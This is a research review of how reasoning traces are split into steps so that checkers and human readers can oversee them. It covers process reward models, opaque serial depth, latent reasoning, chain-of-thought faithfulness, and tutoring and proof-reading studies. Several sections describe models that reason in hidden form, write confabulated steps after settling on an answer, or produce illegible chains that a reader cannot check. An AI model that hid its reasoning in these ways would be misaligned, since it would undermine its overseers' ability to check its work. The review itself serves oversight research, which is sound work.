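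*AdaptiveStep* (2025) begins a new step where the model that wrote the text had low confidence in the next word. A routine calculation stays in one piece, and the text is divided where the reasoning could have gone another way. This is an appealing way to direct attention, but it is weaker for oversight when a model makes a mistake with high confidence, such as getting the number of inches in a foot wrong, because there may be no boundary near the mistake.

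*BioPRM* (2026), a checker for laboratory protocols in biology, keeps its steps fixed and gives one verdict on each step and a separate one on the whole protocol. The whole-protocol verdict could catch a procedure whose steps are individually fine but don't fit together, much as a human reader has to compare the boxed tiles answer with the original question.

Changing how reasoning is divided into steps doesn't always help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* tried several divisions, and none yielded a useful training signal. If the boundaries were the only problem, we might expect at least one division to have worked. The failure suggests that something else was wrong too, perhaps the way the steps were scored, but a negative result from one kind of task can't settle that.

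Software for training checkers can hide these differences. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source toolkit, puts a special marker at the end of every step, and its checker gives a verdict at each marker. The toolkit trains on PRM800K and two other collections, including one built for Math-Shepherd. The marker is the same in all three, regardless of the rule or model used to divide the reasoning into steps. A 2025 survey concluded that the field lacks a principled definition of a step, and this could persist because the tools only need a marker.

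### What smaller steps cost to label

Because human labels are expensive, many projects label steps automatically. A model continues from the end of a step several times, and if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, the step counts as correct. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of steps.

Yang and colleagues ran eight continuations for each of about a million steps, which took roughly 23,040 hours on A100 chips, or about 83 seconds per step. At this rate, labeling a trace of 26 steps takes 36 minutes on one chip, and dividing the same trace into 260 smaller steps would raise that to six hours. Eight continuations per step is still a standard choice, and *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses it for its baseline checker.

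The labels also depend on which model continues the solution. When Yang and colleagues labeled 1,000 solutions with two different models, the models agreed on only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less on solutions with more steps. A weak model may fail to solve the problem from a correct step, while a model that corrects itself may recover from a wrong one. So on long traces the method takes more computation and is less reliable.

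Yang and colleagues avoided the cost by having a reasoning model read each trace and judge every step. People with university degrees then reviewed the judgments, counting one as right only if both the verdict and the stated reason were acceptable. OpenAI's o1 was right on 96% of the material, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 73% and GPT-4o on 67%. Seeing the model's reasons may have made the reviewers more lenient. Still, all three models judged the same steps, and the gap between them is large.

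Human labeling time doesn't grow as simply, because much of it goes into understanding the problem. The labeler of the greatest common factor solution spent 278 seconds on it and gave seven verdicts, counting the alternatives to the third step. That is about 40 seconds per verdict, much more than the 15 seconds allowed earlier for a step with one inference. This is only one labeler on one problem, but it suggests that in short solutions, getting started can take longer than checking each step.

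### From checkers to human readers

There are several reasons to expect the best step size for automatic checkers to differ from the best step size for people.

Fine steps are expensive to label when training a checker, but once it is trained, extra steps add almost no computation. A process reward model like the one Lightman and colleagues built scores every step in a single pass over the solution. A human reader has to orient herself at each step, so fine steps that suit a checker could easily exhaust her.

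Researchers also tend to choose the settings that help a checker pick correct answers, which is a different task from finding errors. Yang and colleagues had checkers pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. Math-Shepherd succeeded on 77.8% of the problems and a checker from the Qwen team on 77.6%. But at judging individual steps, Math-Shepherd scored 0.52 and the Qwen checker 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. A way of dividing reasoning that helps a checker pick answers might therefore not help it locate errors, or might make it worse at locating them.

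The best step size for a checker may also depend on its training data. Yang and colleagues suspect that existing checkers did badly on their traces partly because the steps were longer and more numerous than in the training data. If they are right, such a checker would look best at whatever step size its makers happened to use. The best size also depends on the model. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that a strong model did best with a check every third step and a weaker one with a check at every step. People vary in ability too, which is a reason to doubt that one size will suit every reader.

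The more useful evidence for human oversight is how these projects defined steps for their human annotators. PRM800K's instructions counted being easy to verify as part of what makes a step good. Zheng and colleagues found paragraphs too uneven to judge by a common standard, so they redivided them into logically complete steps. Both choices came from experience getting people to judge thousands of solutions. But neither project had people look for the same errors in solutions divided two different ways, so nobody knows how much these choices improved accuracy.

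Checkers could also help people by showing them which steps to read closely. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* describes a system that finds the lowest-scoring step in a trace and has the model rewrite everything from there. A display for human readers could highlight that step instead. But even a trace with no errors has a lowest-scoring step, and the system rescales the scores within each trace, so the worst step of a sound solution gets the same score as the worst step of a bad one. Readers would need to see the original scores to tell whether the highlighted step was suspect.

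## How much reasoning the written steps leave out

A written step such as "the width is 6 feet" doesn't show how the model got the 6, so a step that looks small could leave out a long calculation. The design of today's language models limits how long that calculation can be.

### Why models have to write out long calculations

Lanham's proposal for shallower models relied on the limit that a fixed number of layers places on a model's reasoning. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have this limit. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but needs the results of the layer below. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer question adds parallel computation but no depth. To get more depth, the model has to write a token and read it back. Writing 100 tokens gives it 100 passes through the layers, one after another.

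The limit applies to serial depth, the number of operations that have to happen in sequence. The tile problem takes five elementary inferences, but its serial depth is three. A model can multiply to get the width and the length at the same time, then convert both to feet, then find the area. So a limit on depth doesn't directly limit step size, because one step could contain many inferences that don't depend on one another.

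*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the number of tokens a transformer writes before answering affects which problems it can solve. If it writes none, it can't solve large enough versions of some ordinary problems, such as deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a route between two places. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the model gains little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any process that moves between a fixed set of states. If the growth is polynomial, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The results about what transformers can't solve depend on unproven but widely accepted conjectures about computation.

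Extra writing never stops being useful, according to a theorem by Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*. Let CoT(r(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve by writing on the order of r(n) tokens for a question of length n. For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)<sup>1+ε</sup>)

With the larger token allowance, transformers can always solve some problem that they can't solve with the smaller one. For example, there is a problem they can solve with about n<sup>1.01</sup> tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. Training therefore can't shorten every chain by making the model do more between tokens.

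Some familiar tasks are known to require a minimum number of written steps, at least for a simplified kind of transformer. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) recounts that the number of steps needed to multiply numbers or find the median of a list grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) concludes that attempts to train models to reason in fewer and fewer steps will probably run into such limits, though deeper models might get around them.

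He and colleagues tested the limit on a task that resembles following objects through repeated shuffles. The model sees a list of rearrangements and has to report their combined effect. The hardest version has 60 possible answers, so a guess is right less than 2% of the time. Small transformers that learned to write the running result after every rearrangement solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased those written results before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had learned to answer directly solved only short lists, though extra layers let them handle somewhat longer ones.

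The researchers also trained models to write chains of different lengths for this task. The models succeeded only when they wrote down the result of each rearrangement. This is a rare case where a model needed small written steps to succeed at all. Most of these models had only four layers, and a larger one might manage several rearrangements per step.

The theory doesn't give a usable number for real questions. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a question would have to be roughly 10<sup>10<sup>34</sup></sup> tokens long before one of these theorems guaranteed that a particular model with 7 billion parameters would fail without a chain of thought. Researchers therefore have to measure how much reasoning a step can leave out in practice.

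### What models can do without writing

Kurtulush gave three open models the same problems under two conditions. In one, the model had to answer within 32 tokens for school arithmetic and 64 for competition mathematics. In the other, it could write up to 2,048 tokens.

| Model | School arithmetic, answer only | School arithmetic, with chain | Competition mathematics, answer only | Competition mathematics, with chain |
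|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 13.8% | 73.6% | 4.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 23.1% | 91.1% | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 39.9% | 93.8% | 31.9% | 87.3% |

Writing out the working helped a lot, but the answer-only columns are better evidence of how much reasoning a step can hide. The arithmetic problems take two to eight steps, and the largest model solved 40% of them with almost no written working. A model like this could plausibly solve the tile problem in one coarse step. As a measure of unwritten reasoning, 40% is probably somewhat high, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training and a few dozen tokens leave room for a little working.

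The largest model's accuracy on competition problems fell steadily from 45.5% to 15.4% as the problems' serial depth increased when it gave only an answer, but stayed roughly level when it wrote out a chain of thought. Because the decline was steady, there doesn't seem to be a fixed number of inferences that this model can do silently before it has to write.

Whether a model can leave out a written step depends on more than its depth. A two-hop question, such as where the director of a certain film was born, requires two facts in sequence. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes evidence that models answer such questions in stages, with different layers handling different parts. But a model can have learned both facts and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models combine facts reliably when the second fact appears in the kind of context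 the model was trained on, and fail when it doesn't. The same model may therefore need to write out the first inference on one topic but not on another.

Kurtulush found that writing out a chain of reasoning raised models' scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and school science by at most 4.6 percentage points. The models could usually answer without one, so when such a model writes out its reasoning, a reader can't assume it needed the text to reach its answer.

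All three models are small by current standards. Larger frontier models may leave out more reasoning in a single step, so these figures are better read as a minimum for those models.

### Measuring hidden depth

A more general approach is to calculate the most unwritten reasoning that a model's design would allow. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats a model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret. In an ordinary language model, every written token counts as interpretable, so the longest hidden path is the one that produces a single token.

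Parallel work adds little to this depth. A circuit can add four numbers in two rounds, by adding two pairs and then their totals, and 4,096 numbers in twelve. Making a model wider therefore increases its depth much less than adding layers does. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662, only 2.6 times as high, for the one with 27 billion.

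Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version of the measure that developers could report. For a standard transformer with L layers, whose internal vectors contain d numbers each, reading a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> d⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers and a text of 32,768 tokens, this gives 64 × (52 + 15 + 17) = 5,376. Doubling the width would raise the depth by about 5%, and doubling the number of layers would double it.

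Readers can't use these figures to work out how many elementary inferences a step may contain. The operations are additions and multiplications inside the network, and nobody has a rule for how many of them it takes to divide 60 by 12. The figures are also upper bounds, because a model may never use most of the depth available to it.

The measure is more useful for comparing models. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly in recent years and that no open model reasoning in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers of closed models rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate it. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

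Written steps can get larger even when a model's depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a training method that gradually teaches a model to do several steps of its chain of thought in one pass. The model keeps the same layers, and therefore the same depth, but makes more inferences between written results. On the tile problem, a model that used to write all five operations might learn to write only the width, the length and the area. The reader would then see the medium version, although the calculated limit would be the same.

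### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some researchers want models to reason without writing text. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden vector back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. This is faster and may carry more information, but a person can no longer read the intermediate results.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared how hidden depth would grow under several designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the vectors and T the total number of tokens. The formulas leave out constant factors.

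| Design | Hidden depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden information from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought with K hidden steps | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Permanent memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A thousand latent steps would raise the depth of the 64-layer example from 5,376 to more than five million. A looped transformer, which sends its data through the same layers several times, falls in between. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as a normal 120-layer model, but a developer could also run them twenty times.

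Estimates of hidden reasoning can depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens together and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its hidden depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes between the rounds, and at only 1.1 times if they can.

People may sometimes be able to read hidden steps. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied latent reasoning models with up to about 1 billion parameters, trained with two methods, Coconut and CODI. They translated each hidden vector into the ten words or numbers closest to it and searched these for a known correct solution. One problem asked how long someone took to finish three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The translated vectors included 30,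 then 40, then 70, the results a person would write down.

For arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, this search found a complete solution in as many as 65% to 93% of cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a way to extract and test a solution without knowing the right one in advance. It worked for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. This makes it less useful for oversight, because a reader needs the reasoning most when the answer is wrong. Failing to find a readable solution could still be a sign that the answer is wrong.

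The study also found that the models often didn't need their hidden steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, they almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the latent reasoning. The hidden steps mattered more for arithmetic, but even there they did no better than ordinary written steps when both had the same training. So current latent models may be easy to read partly because they make little use of their extra depth. Larger models that use it fully could be much harder to read.

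### Written steps that the answer doesn't need

Written steps can also have the opposite problem and include text that the model could have done without. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting chains short, inserting mistakes or replacing the text with filler, then checking whether the model still gave the same answer. How much the model relied on the chain varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models relied on it less.

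In another 2023 experiment, reported in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried something close to Ought's isolated steps. They had a model split a question into smaller ones and answer each in a separate context. The final answers depended more on the written reasoning than they did with an ordinary chain of thought, but were somewhat less accurate. For the reasons Ought gave, the separation probably mattered at least as much as the size of the pieces.

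Current models seem to need their chains for hard problems. When He and colleagues erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them, but shuffling whole sentences didn't lower it at all. A finished chain usually contains the answer, and the model can find it whatever order the sentences are in. A person checking whether each line follows from earlier ones needs the original order, so a model's ability to use a chain is a poor guide to whether a reader can check it.

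To find out which sentences matter, *Thought Anchors* (2025) regenerates a chain from a chosen sentence onward many times and compares the resulting answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) writes the measure as

importance(S<sub>i</sub>) = D<sub>KL</sub>[p(A′ | T<sub>i</sub> ≉ S<sub>i</sub>) ‖ p(A)]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers when sentence S<sub>i</sub> is present, and p(A′) is the distribution when a sentence T<sub>i</sub> with a different meaning replaces it. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the two distributions differ, so a sentence scores zero if replacing it doesn't change the distribution of final answers.

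In *Thought Anchors*, sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than those that did a calculation or recalled a fact, in both of the models based on DeepSeek-R1 that were tested. The measure compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written, which is usually another reasonable sentence. If the model leaves out "60 ÷ 12 = 5" at one point, it can do the division a line later, so the sentence would score close to zero even though a false version of it could ruin the answer. The low scores for calculations therefore don't show that readers can skip the arithmetic, or that splitting it into finer steps is a waste of effort.

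*Thought Branches* confirms that ideas often return after a researcher removes them. It therefore proposes a stricter test that measures what happens when an idea is missing from the rest of the trace. Readers probably need such tests, because people did poorly at guessing which earlier sentence had influenced a later one.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when a model settles on its answer. After each reasoning step, they used the model's hidden layers to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this passed 30%. They then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. On the rest, the model had usually committed before the answer appeared.

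The most common mismatch, at 58.0% of those detected, was a step during which the estimate barely moved. Li and colleagues call these confabulated steps because the model appears to go on reasoning after it has settled on an answer. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the text of these steps with other material, but replacing neighboring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. When they cut traces off at these steps, the models were right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut the same traces off at random steps.

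The replacement test is more convincing than the cutting test. A step that comes after the model's answer is determined is likely to be late in the trace, so cutting there may leave more of the useful reasoning in place than a random cut does. Together, though, the tests suggest that readers can spend much of their time on steps that no longer affect the answer. These steps are hard to recognize from the text. Three language models given only the traces put 82% of the cases they inspected into a different category.

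Li and colleagues also looked for hidden reasoning, which they define as a large jump in the estimate between neighboring steps without a matching change in the text. Readers would most want smaller steps at these jumps, because the model may have worked something out without writing it down. Cutting the trace there raised accuracy on average, though it should have lowered accuracy if the model still had work to do. The researchers suggest that many jumps mark the moment when the model finishes settling on its answer. That may be right, but one large unwritten inference that completed the solution would give the same result, so we can't tell from this test how much the model did between the two steps.

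The estimate tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one. To find the step where a trace went wrong, a reader would need a measure that also tracks the wrong answer.

Some traces are hard to read simply because parts of them are unintelligible. In a 2025 study of 14 reasoning models, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose found that many models wrote such traces and then gave a clear answer. Claude models were an exception. Accuracy fell sharply when a model could use only the legible parts of its reasoning, so the illegible text seemed to help. But when the same model tried a question repeatedly, its more legible attempts were no more or less likely to be right, so it is unclear how much of the illegible text was useful.

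For a reader, an unintelligible paragraph is one large step, however long it is. Hidden depth doesn't capture this, because Sheffield and colleagues count garbled text as readable if it comes from a model that originally learned to imitate human writing. They chose this definition so that developers can calculate depth before training begins, and they acknowledge that keeping the text legible is a separate problem.

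### What finer steps cost the model

Requiring smaller steps could also make a model less accurate. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that accuracy peaks at a reasoning length that depends on the model and task. According to *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), this length is longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models.

Comparing several answers to the same question shows a similar pattern. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten answers to each question by length. One model was most accurate in its second-shortest answers to competition problems and its fourth-shortest answers to school arithmetic. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), compared with a random choice, choosing the shortest of several chains raised average accuracy in mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, and choosing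 the longest lowered average accuracy across all the tests by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

These results are weaker evidence against small steps than they seem. A model often writes more because it is stuck, so the length may result from failure rather than cause it. Longer chains also don't necessarily have smaller steps, and none of the comparisons tested the same solution written in smaller steps.

Small steps could still plausibly do harm. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) describes an explanation by Wu and colleagues, in which large steps are hard to get right and each extra step is another opportunity for a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a solution contains 120 elementary inferences, with s in each step, and that a weaker model gets a step wrong with probability 0.2% + 0.05% × s<sup>2</sup> and a stronger one with probability 0.2% + 0.0125% × s<sup>2</sup>.

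| Inferences per step | Weaker model gets every step right | Stronger model gets every step right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 77% |
| 2 | 79% | 86% |
| 4 | 74% | 89% |
| 12 | 46% | 82% |

The weaker model does best with two inferences per step and the stronger one with four. Making each model write one inference at a time lowers accuracy by about five percentage points for the weaker one and eleven for the stronger one. If something like this holds in practice, a fixed rule about step size would lower accuracy more as models improve. But the explanation depends on how quickly errors increase with step size, and *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* points out that Wu and colleagues had to make specific assumptions about this.

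When a model makes fewer mistakes, the reader doesn't always miss fewer of them. The reader in the earlier calculation catches 90% of errors in steps of one inference and 67% in steps of four. With unlimited time, she would miss an error in about 2% of the stronger model's solutions with one-inference steps and 4% with four-inference steps, even though the model produces twice as many flawed solutions with the smaller steps. With only 1,000 seconds, she would miss an error in about 11% of solutions at one inference per step, 3% at three and 4% at four. Whether smaller steps are worth the loss of accuracy therefore depends on how much of the chain someone will read.

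A model can fail abruptly if it writes too little. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) finds that a model solves a given question only if its chain is longer than a certain number of tokens. This is one of the few sharp thresholds reported, but it differs from question to question and concerns whether the model can solve the problem, not whether a reader can catch its errors. A developer who asks for very large steps to save reading time might therefore lose some correct answers.

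### Setting a limit on hidden work

In principle, a developer could enforce small steps by limiting a model's hidden depth. The limit would have to be very low to help someone checking arithmetic. The largest model that Kurtulush tested has 64 layers and could do several operations in sequence without writing them down. A model that couldn't do even three would have to be far shallower and would probably be much less capable.

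Current model designs restrict large pieces of hidden reasoning more than small ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems, so a model with limited depth should struggle to do much planning before it writes the next word. A developer who switched to latent reasoning would lose that assurance, even if the model's visible answers were as tidy as before.

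Limiting how much reasoning a model can do between tokens leaves fewer places for an unwritten error, but the written steps can still be wrong. A model that can make only one inference at a time can still write "60 ÷ 12 = 6" and use the 6 in the next line, so someone still has to check the division. It can also write the correct division without using the result.

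## Evidence from tutoring, proofs and code review

Tutors, mathematicians and programmers had to decide how much of someone else's work to check at once long before language models wrote out their reasoning. Researchers have measured the results of some of those decisions, most thoroughly in tutoring.

### Feedback on answers, steps and substeps

VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, compares tutoring methods by how many inferences a student makes between one chance to interact with the tutor and the next. This is almost the same as step size. (ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems, programs that help while a student is still working on a problem.)

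With answer-based software, the student solves the problem on paper and enters only the result. Step-based software responds to each line of the solution, such as an equation or a force drawn on a diagram. With substep-based software, the student discusses the reasoning behind a line in a typed conversation. A human tutor can step in at any point.

Many researchers expected finer feedback to teach better, because a student who hears "wrong" after a long chain of steps has to search all of it for the mistake. VanLehn tested this by collecting experiments that compared each pair of methods. The effects in the table are differences in average test scores, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means students scored higher with the method named first, and the last column gives the share of results that were statistically reliable.

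| Comparison | Results | Mean effect | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based and no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based and no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based and no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human and no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based and answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based and answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Human and answer-based | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
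| Substep-based and step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human and step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human and substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

VanLehn concludes that tutoring helps more as feedback becomes more detailed, but that the benefit levels off once students get feedback on each step. He calls this the interaction plateau. Software that gave feedback on each step did nearly as well as human tutors, and both did much better than software that gave feedback only on answers.

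The flat part of this curve is better supported than the rise from answers to steps. Only three of the 26 direct comparisons among step-based, substep-based and human tutoring found a reliable difference. The evidence for the rise comes mostly from comparing separate groups of studies, since only two experiments tested answer-based against step-based tutoring directly. The one experiment that compared human tutors with answer-based software found practically no difference, which doesn't fit the curve.

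Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, call it paradoxical that the older step-based programs had an effect of 0.76 standard deviations and the more sophisticated substep-based ones only 0.40. Direct comparisons slightly favor the substep-based programs, so the gap probably reflects differences between the studies more than any harm from finer feedback. Kulik and Fletcher also cite a review in which students using tutoring software scored 0.25 standard deviations below students with human tutors. That is close to VanLehn's 0.21, so the benefit of finer-grained tutoring may keep rising slightly rather than reach a plateau.

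Some of the experiments varied the step size of the feedback while keeping its content the same. When the physics program Andes detected a misconception, it showed the student about 300 words of explanation. Another version led the student through the same explanation in short questions and answers. The dialogue did better in the first study, but that study did not control the content properly. Three later studies, with 26, 21 and 12 students, found no advantage for the dialogue, although studies that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

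In a larger series of seven experiments, students learned about as much from two dialogue programs and a step-based program as from human tutors, with one exception. Human tutors did better than the step-based program when students who had never taken college physics used material written for students who had. Finer feedback may therefore help most when the material is too hard for the learner. Similarly, step size probably matters more to a reader who couldn't solve the problem herself.

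### Choosing which small steps to use

Later studies examined whether small steps had failed to help because tutors used them badly. *The More the Merrier?* (Chi, VanLehn and Litman, 2010) tested this with Cordillera, a physics program that breaks each step into smaller moves. At about 260 points in the training, the program either asked the student for the next piece of reasoning or supplied it. The researchers used records of earlier students to train two sets of rules for making these choices, one to increase learning and the other to reduce it.

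The 57 students who finished spent about the same time on either version, but those with the better rules scored 0.86 standard deviations higher. They were reliably ahead on seven of the eight physics concepts tested. VanLehn reports a similar advantage, 0.84, over a version that chose at random, so the poor rules were not an unfairly weak comparison.

Chi, Jordan and VanLehn (2014), in *When Is Tutorial Dialogue More Effective Than Step-Based Tutoring?*, then compared Cordillera with Andes.

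| Program | Students | Average training time | Learning compared with Andes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andes, step-based | 33 | 116 minutes | |
| Cordillera, random choices | 64 | 280 minutes | No significant difference |
| Cordillera, rules guided by experts | 37 | 294 minutes | No significant difference |
| Cordillera, best learned rules | 29 | 260 minutes | Significantly better |

With the best rules, students' average score on the final test, adjusted for their earlier scores, was 64%, compared with 51% for students who used Andes. The advantage held on five of six measures when the researchers also accounted for training time. With the other rules, the smaller steps took more than twice as long and brought no measurable benefit.

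The comparison doesn't isolate step size. Unlike Andes, Cordillera also asked students to justify important steps and discussed physics concepts during the problems, and the two groups took part in different years. The result is still evidence against splitting everything equally finely, which ReasonDiag, the tool for reading long traces, also avoids.

All these studies measured how much students learned, which can differ from how many errors anyone caught. A student who is told that her equation is wrong may work out the rest herself and learn from doing so. Error detection could therefore keep improving as steps shrink, even after learning plateaus.

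VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews research showing that tutors spot mistakes in students' work quite accurately by comparing each step with what they would have done. But they rarely find out which misconception caused a mistake, and being told typically doesn't improve their teaching. A reader who knows how to solve a problem might likewise recognize a false step in a model's reasoning without being able to explain what caused it. Tutors have an easier job than such a reader, though, because they usually know the solution and see each step as the student writes it.

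The same review gives a reason not to rely on readers' own sense of whether the steps are small enough, since a reader who says she followed every line may still have missed the error. Among students' comments on their own understanding, 85% were positive for those who went on to learn little, compared with 54% for those who learned more.

### Where people put the boundaries

Step-based feedback assumes that a solution has natural stopping points. In algebra or physics, the next one can be the end of the next line a student would ordinarily write. To find such points in programming, Dannath and colleagues gave six experienced students recordings of beginners writing short Python programs, with loose instructions to mark each point where the beginner seemed to have completed a small chunk of the solution.

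The six agreed fairly well, with an average score of 0.7 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tested eight automatic rules against the human marks using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rule misses boundaries or adds extra ones. Marking a boundary at each completed line scored highest, at 0.73. Marking changes to the program's control flow, such as a new loop, scored 0.60, and marking pauses in typing scored 0.41.

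The annotators gave a different description of what they were doing. Five of the six put solving a subtask among their three most important criteria, and none included adding or changing a line. Both descriptions can be accurate, because one line often completes one subtask in very short programs. The match was weaker for the group with harder tasks, at 0.70 against 0.76.

So a basic rule based on line breaks may come close to human judgment in simple work, but it would be risky to assume the same for a long model trace. The study also did not test whether people find more errors when the step boundaries are where they would have put them. Dannath and colleagues also suggest that more skilled programmers may naturally work in larger steps.

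### Proofs that a reader can expand

Mathematicians have a way to avoid choosing one step size for everyone. In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommends writing proofs as a hierarchy, in which each step has its own proof made of smaller steps. Here is a proof in that style that if n is an odd number, then 8 divides n² − 1:

1. n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
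2. n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
3. 8 divides n² − 1.

A reader who finds the third line too quick can open it:

- 3.1. Either k or k + 1 is even, because they are neighbors.
- 3.2. So k(k + 1) = 2m for some whole number m.
- 3.3. By step 2, n² − 1 = 4 × 2m = 8m.

A reader who can do the algebra in her head doesn't have to open the second line. Lamport's rule of thumb for authors is to expand a proof until its lowest steps are obvious, then expand it once more. He saw why this was necessary when he tried to explain a half-page proof from a respected topology textbook to beginners and wrote five pages before realizing that the proof was wrong.

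The format also requires the author to show at each level that the smaller steps establish the larger one. In the boxed tiles example, the author would have to write a line explaining why 60 square feet is the area of the floor, and no valid explanation exists. A flat list of small steps has no such line, so the reader has to remember to check the connection herself.

A model could write its reasoning in this hierarchical way, but that would help only if the lower steps actually supported the upper ones. ReasonDiag adds its section summaries after the model has finished, so a summary can be neater than the reasoning beneath it. Lamport's evidence is mostly his own experience as an author, and an author finding a flaw while expanding a proof doesn't show that a reader of the expanded version would find it too.

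### Justifications that nobody wrote down

Experiments in which people read mathematical proofs have found that they often miss an error in the connection between two lines. In *Proof Validation in Real Analysis* (2005), Lara Alcock and Keith Weber gave 13 undergraduates a short argument that showed √n always increases as n increases and concluded that √n grows without limit. Both statements are true, but the second doesn't follow from the first, because the sequence 1 − 1/n also always increases but never reaches 1.

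Six of the 13 students rejected the argument, but only two did so for a sound mathematical reason. More could see the problem once the interviewer drew their attention to it, so it seems many had the knowledge but didn't think to check the unstated rule.

To expose the fault, the author would have to write the missing rule, "every increasing sequence grows without limit", as a separate step. Asking a model for shorter steps might therefore help less than asking it which rule connects each step to the one before.

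Experts seem more likely to look for the rules that justify each step in a proof. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out how one line led to the next. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas.

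The study also started a dispute about skimming. Mathematicians often say that they first skim a proof for its main idea and then read it closely. Inglis and Alcock saw little sign of this, because the first pass through a proof took about half of the total reading time on average. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos reanalyzed the data in a 2013 reply and concluded that mathematicians frequently did skim first. Inglis and Alcock then responded to that reply. If experts do skim first, they could benefit from a display that starts with a few large steps.

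Even experts disagree about how large a gap a step may leave. Some of the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study gave opposite verdicts on the same short proof. In a 2013 survey, Inglis and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians about one calculus argument and again found substantial disagreement. Those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised.

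Explaining the connections for readers can also make them remember less of a proof. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) studied proofs with spoken commentary and animations that pointed out the logical relationships. Students who used them did about as well on an immediate test as students who read an ordinary written proof, but remembered less later. Eye tracking in a second study suggested that they put in less effort when the commentary wasn't playing. By contrast, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) found that students understood proofs better after brief training in explaining each line to themselves.

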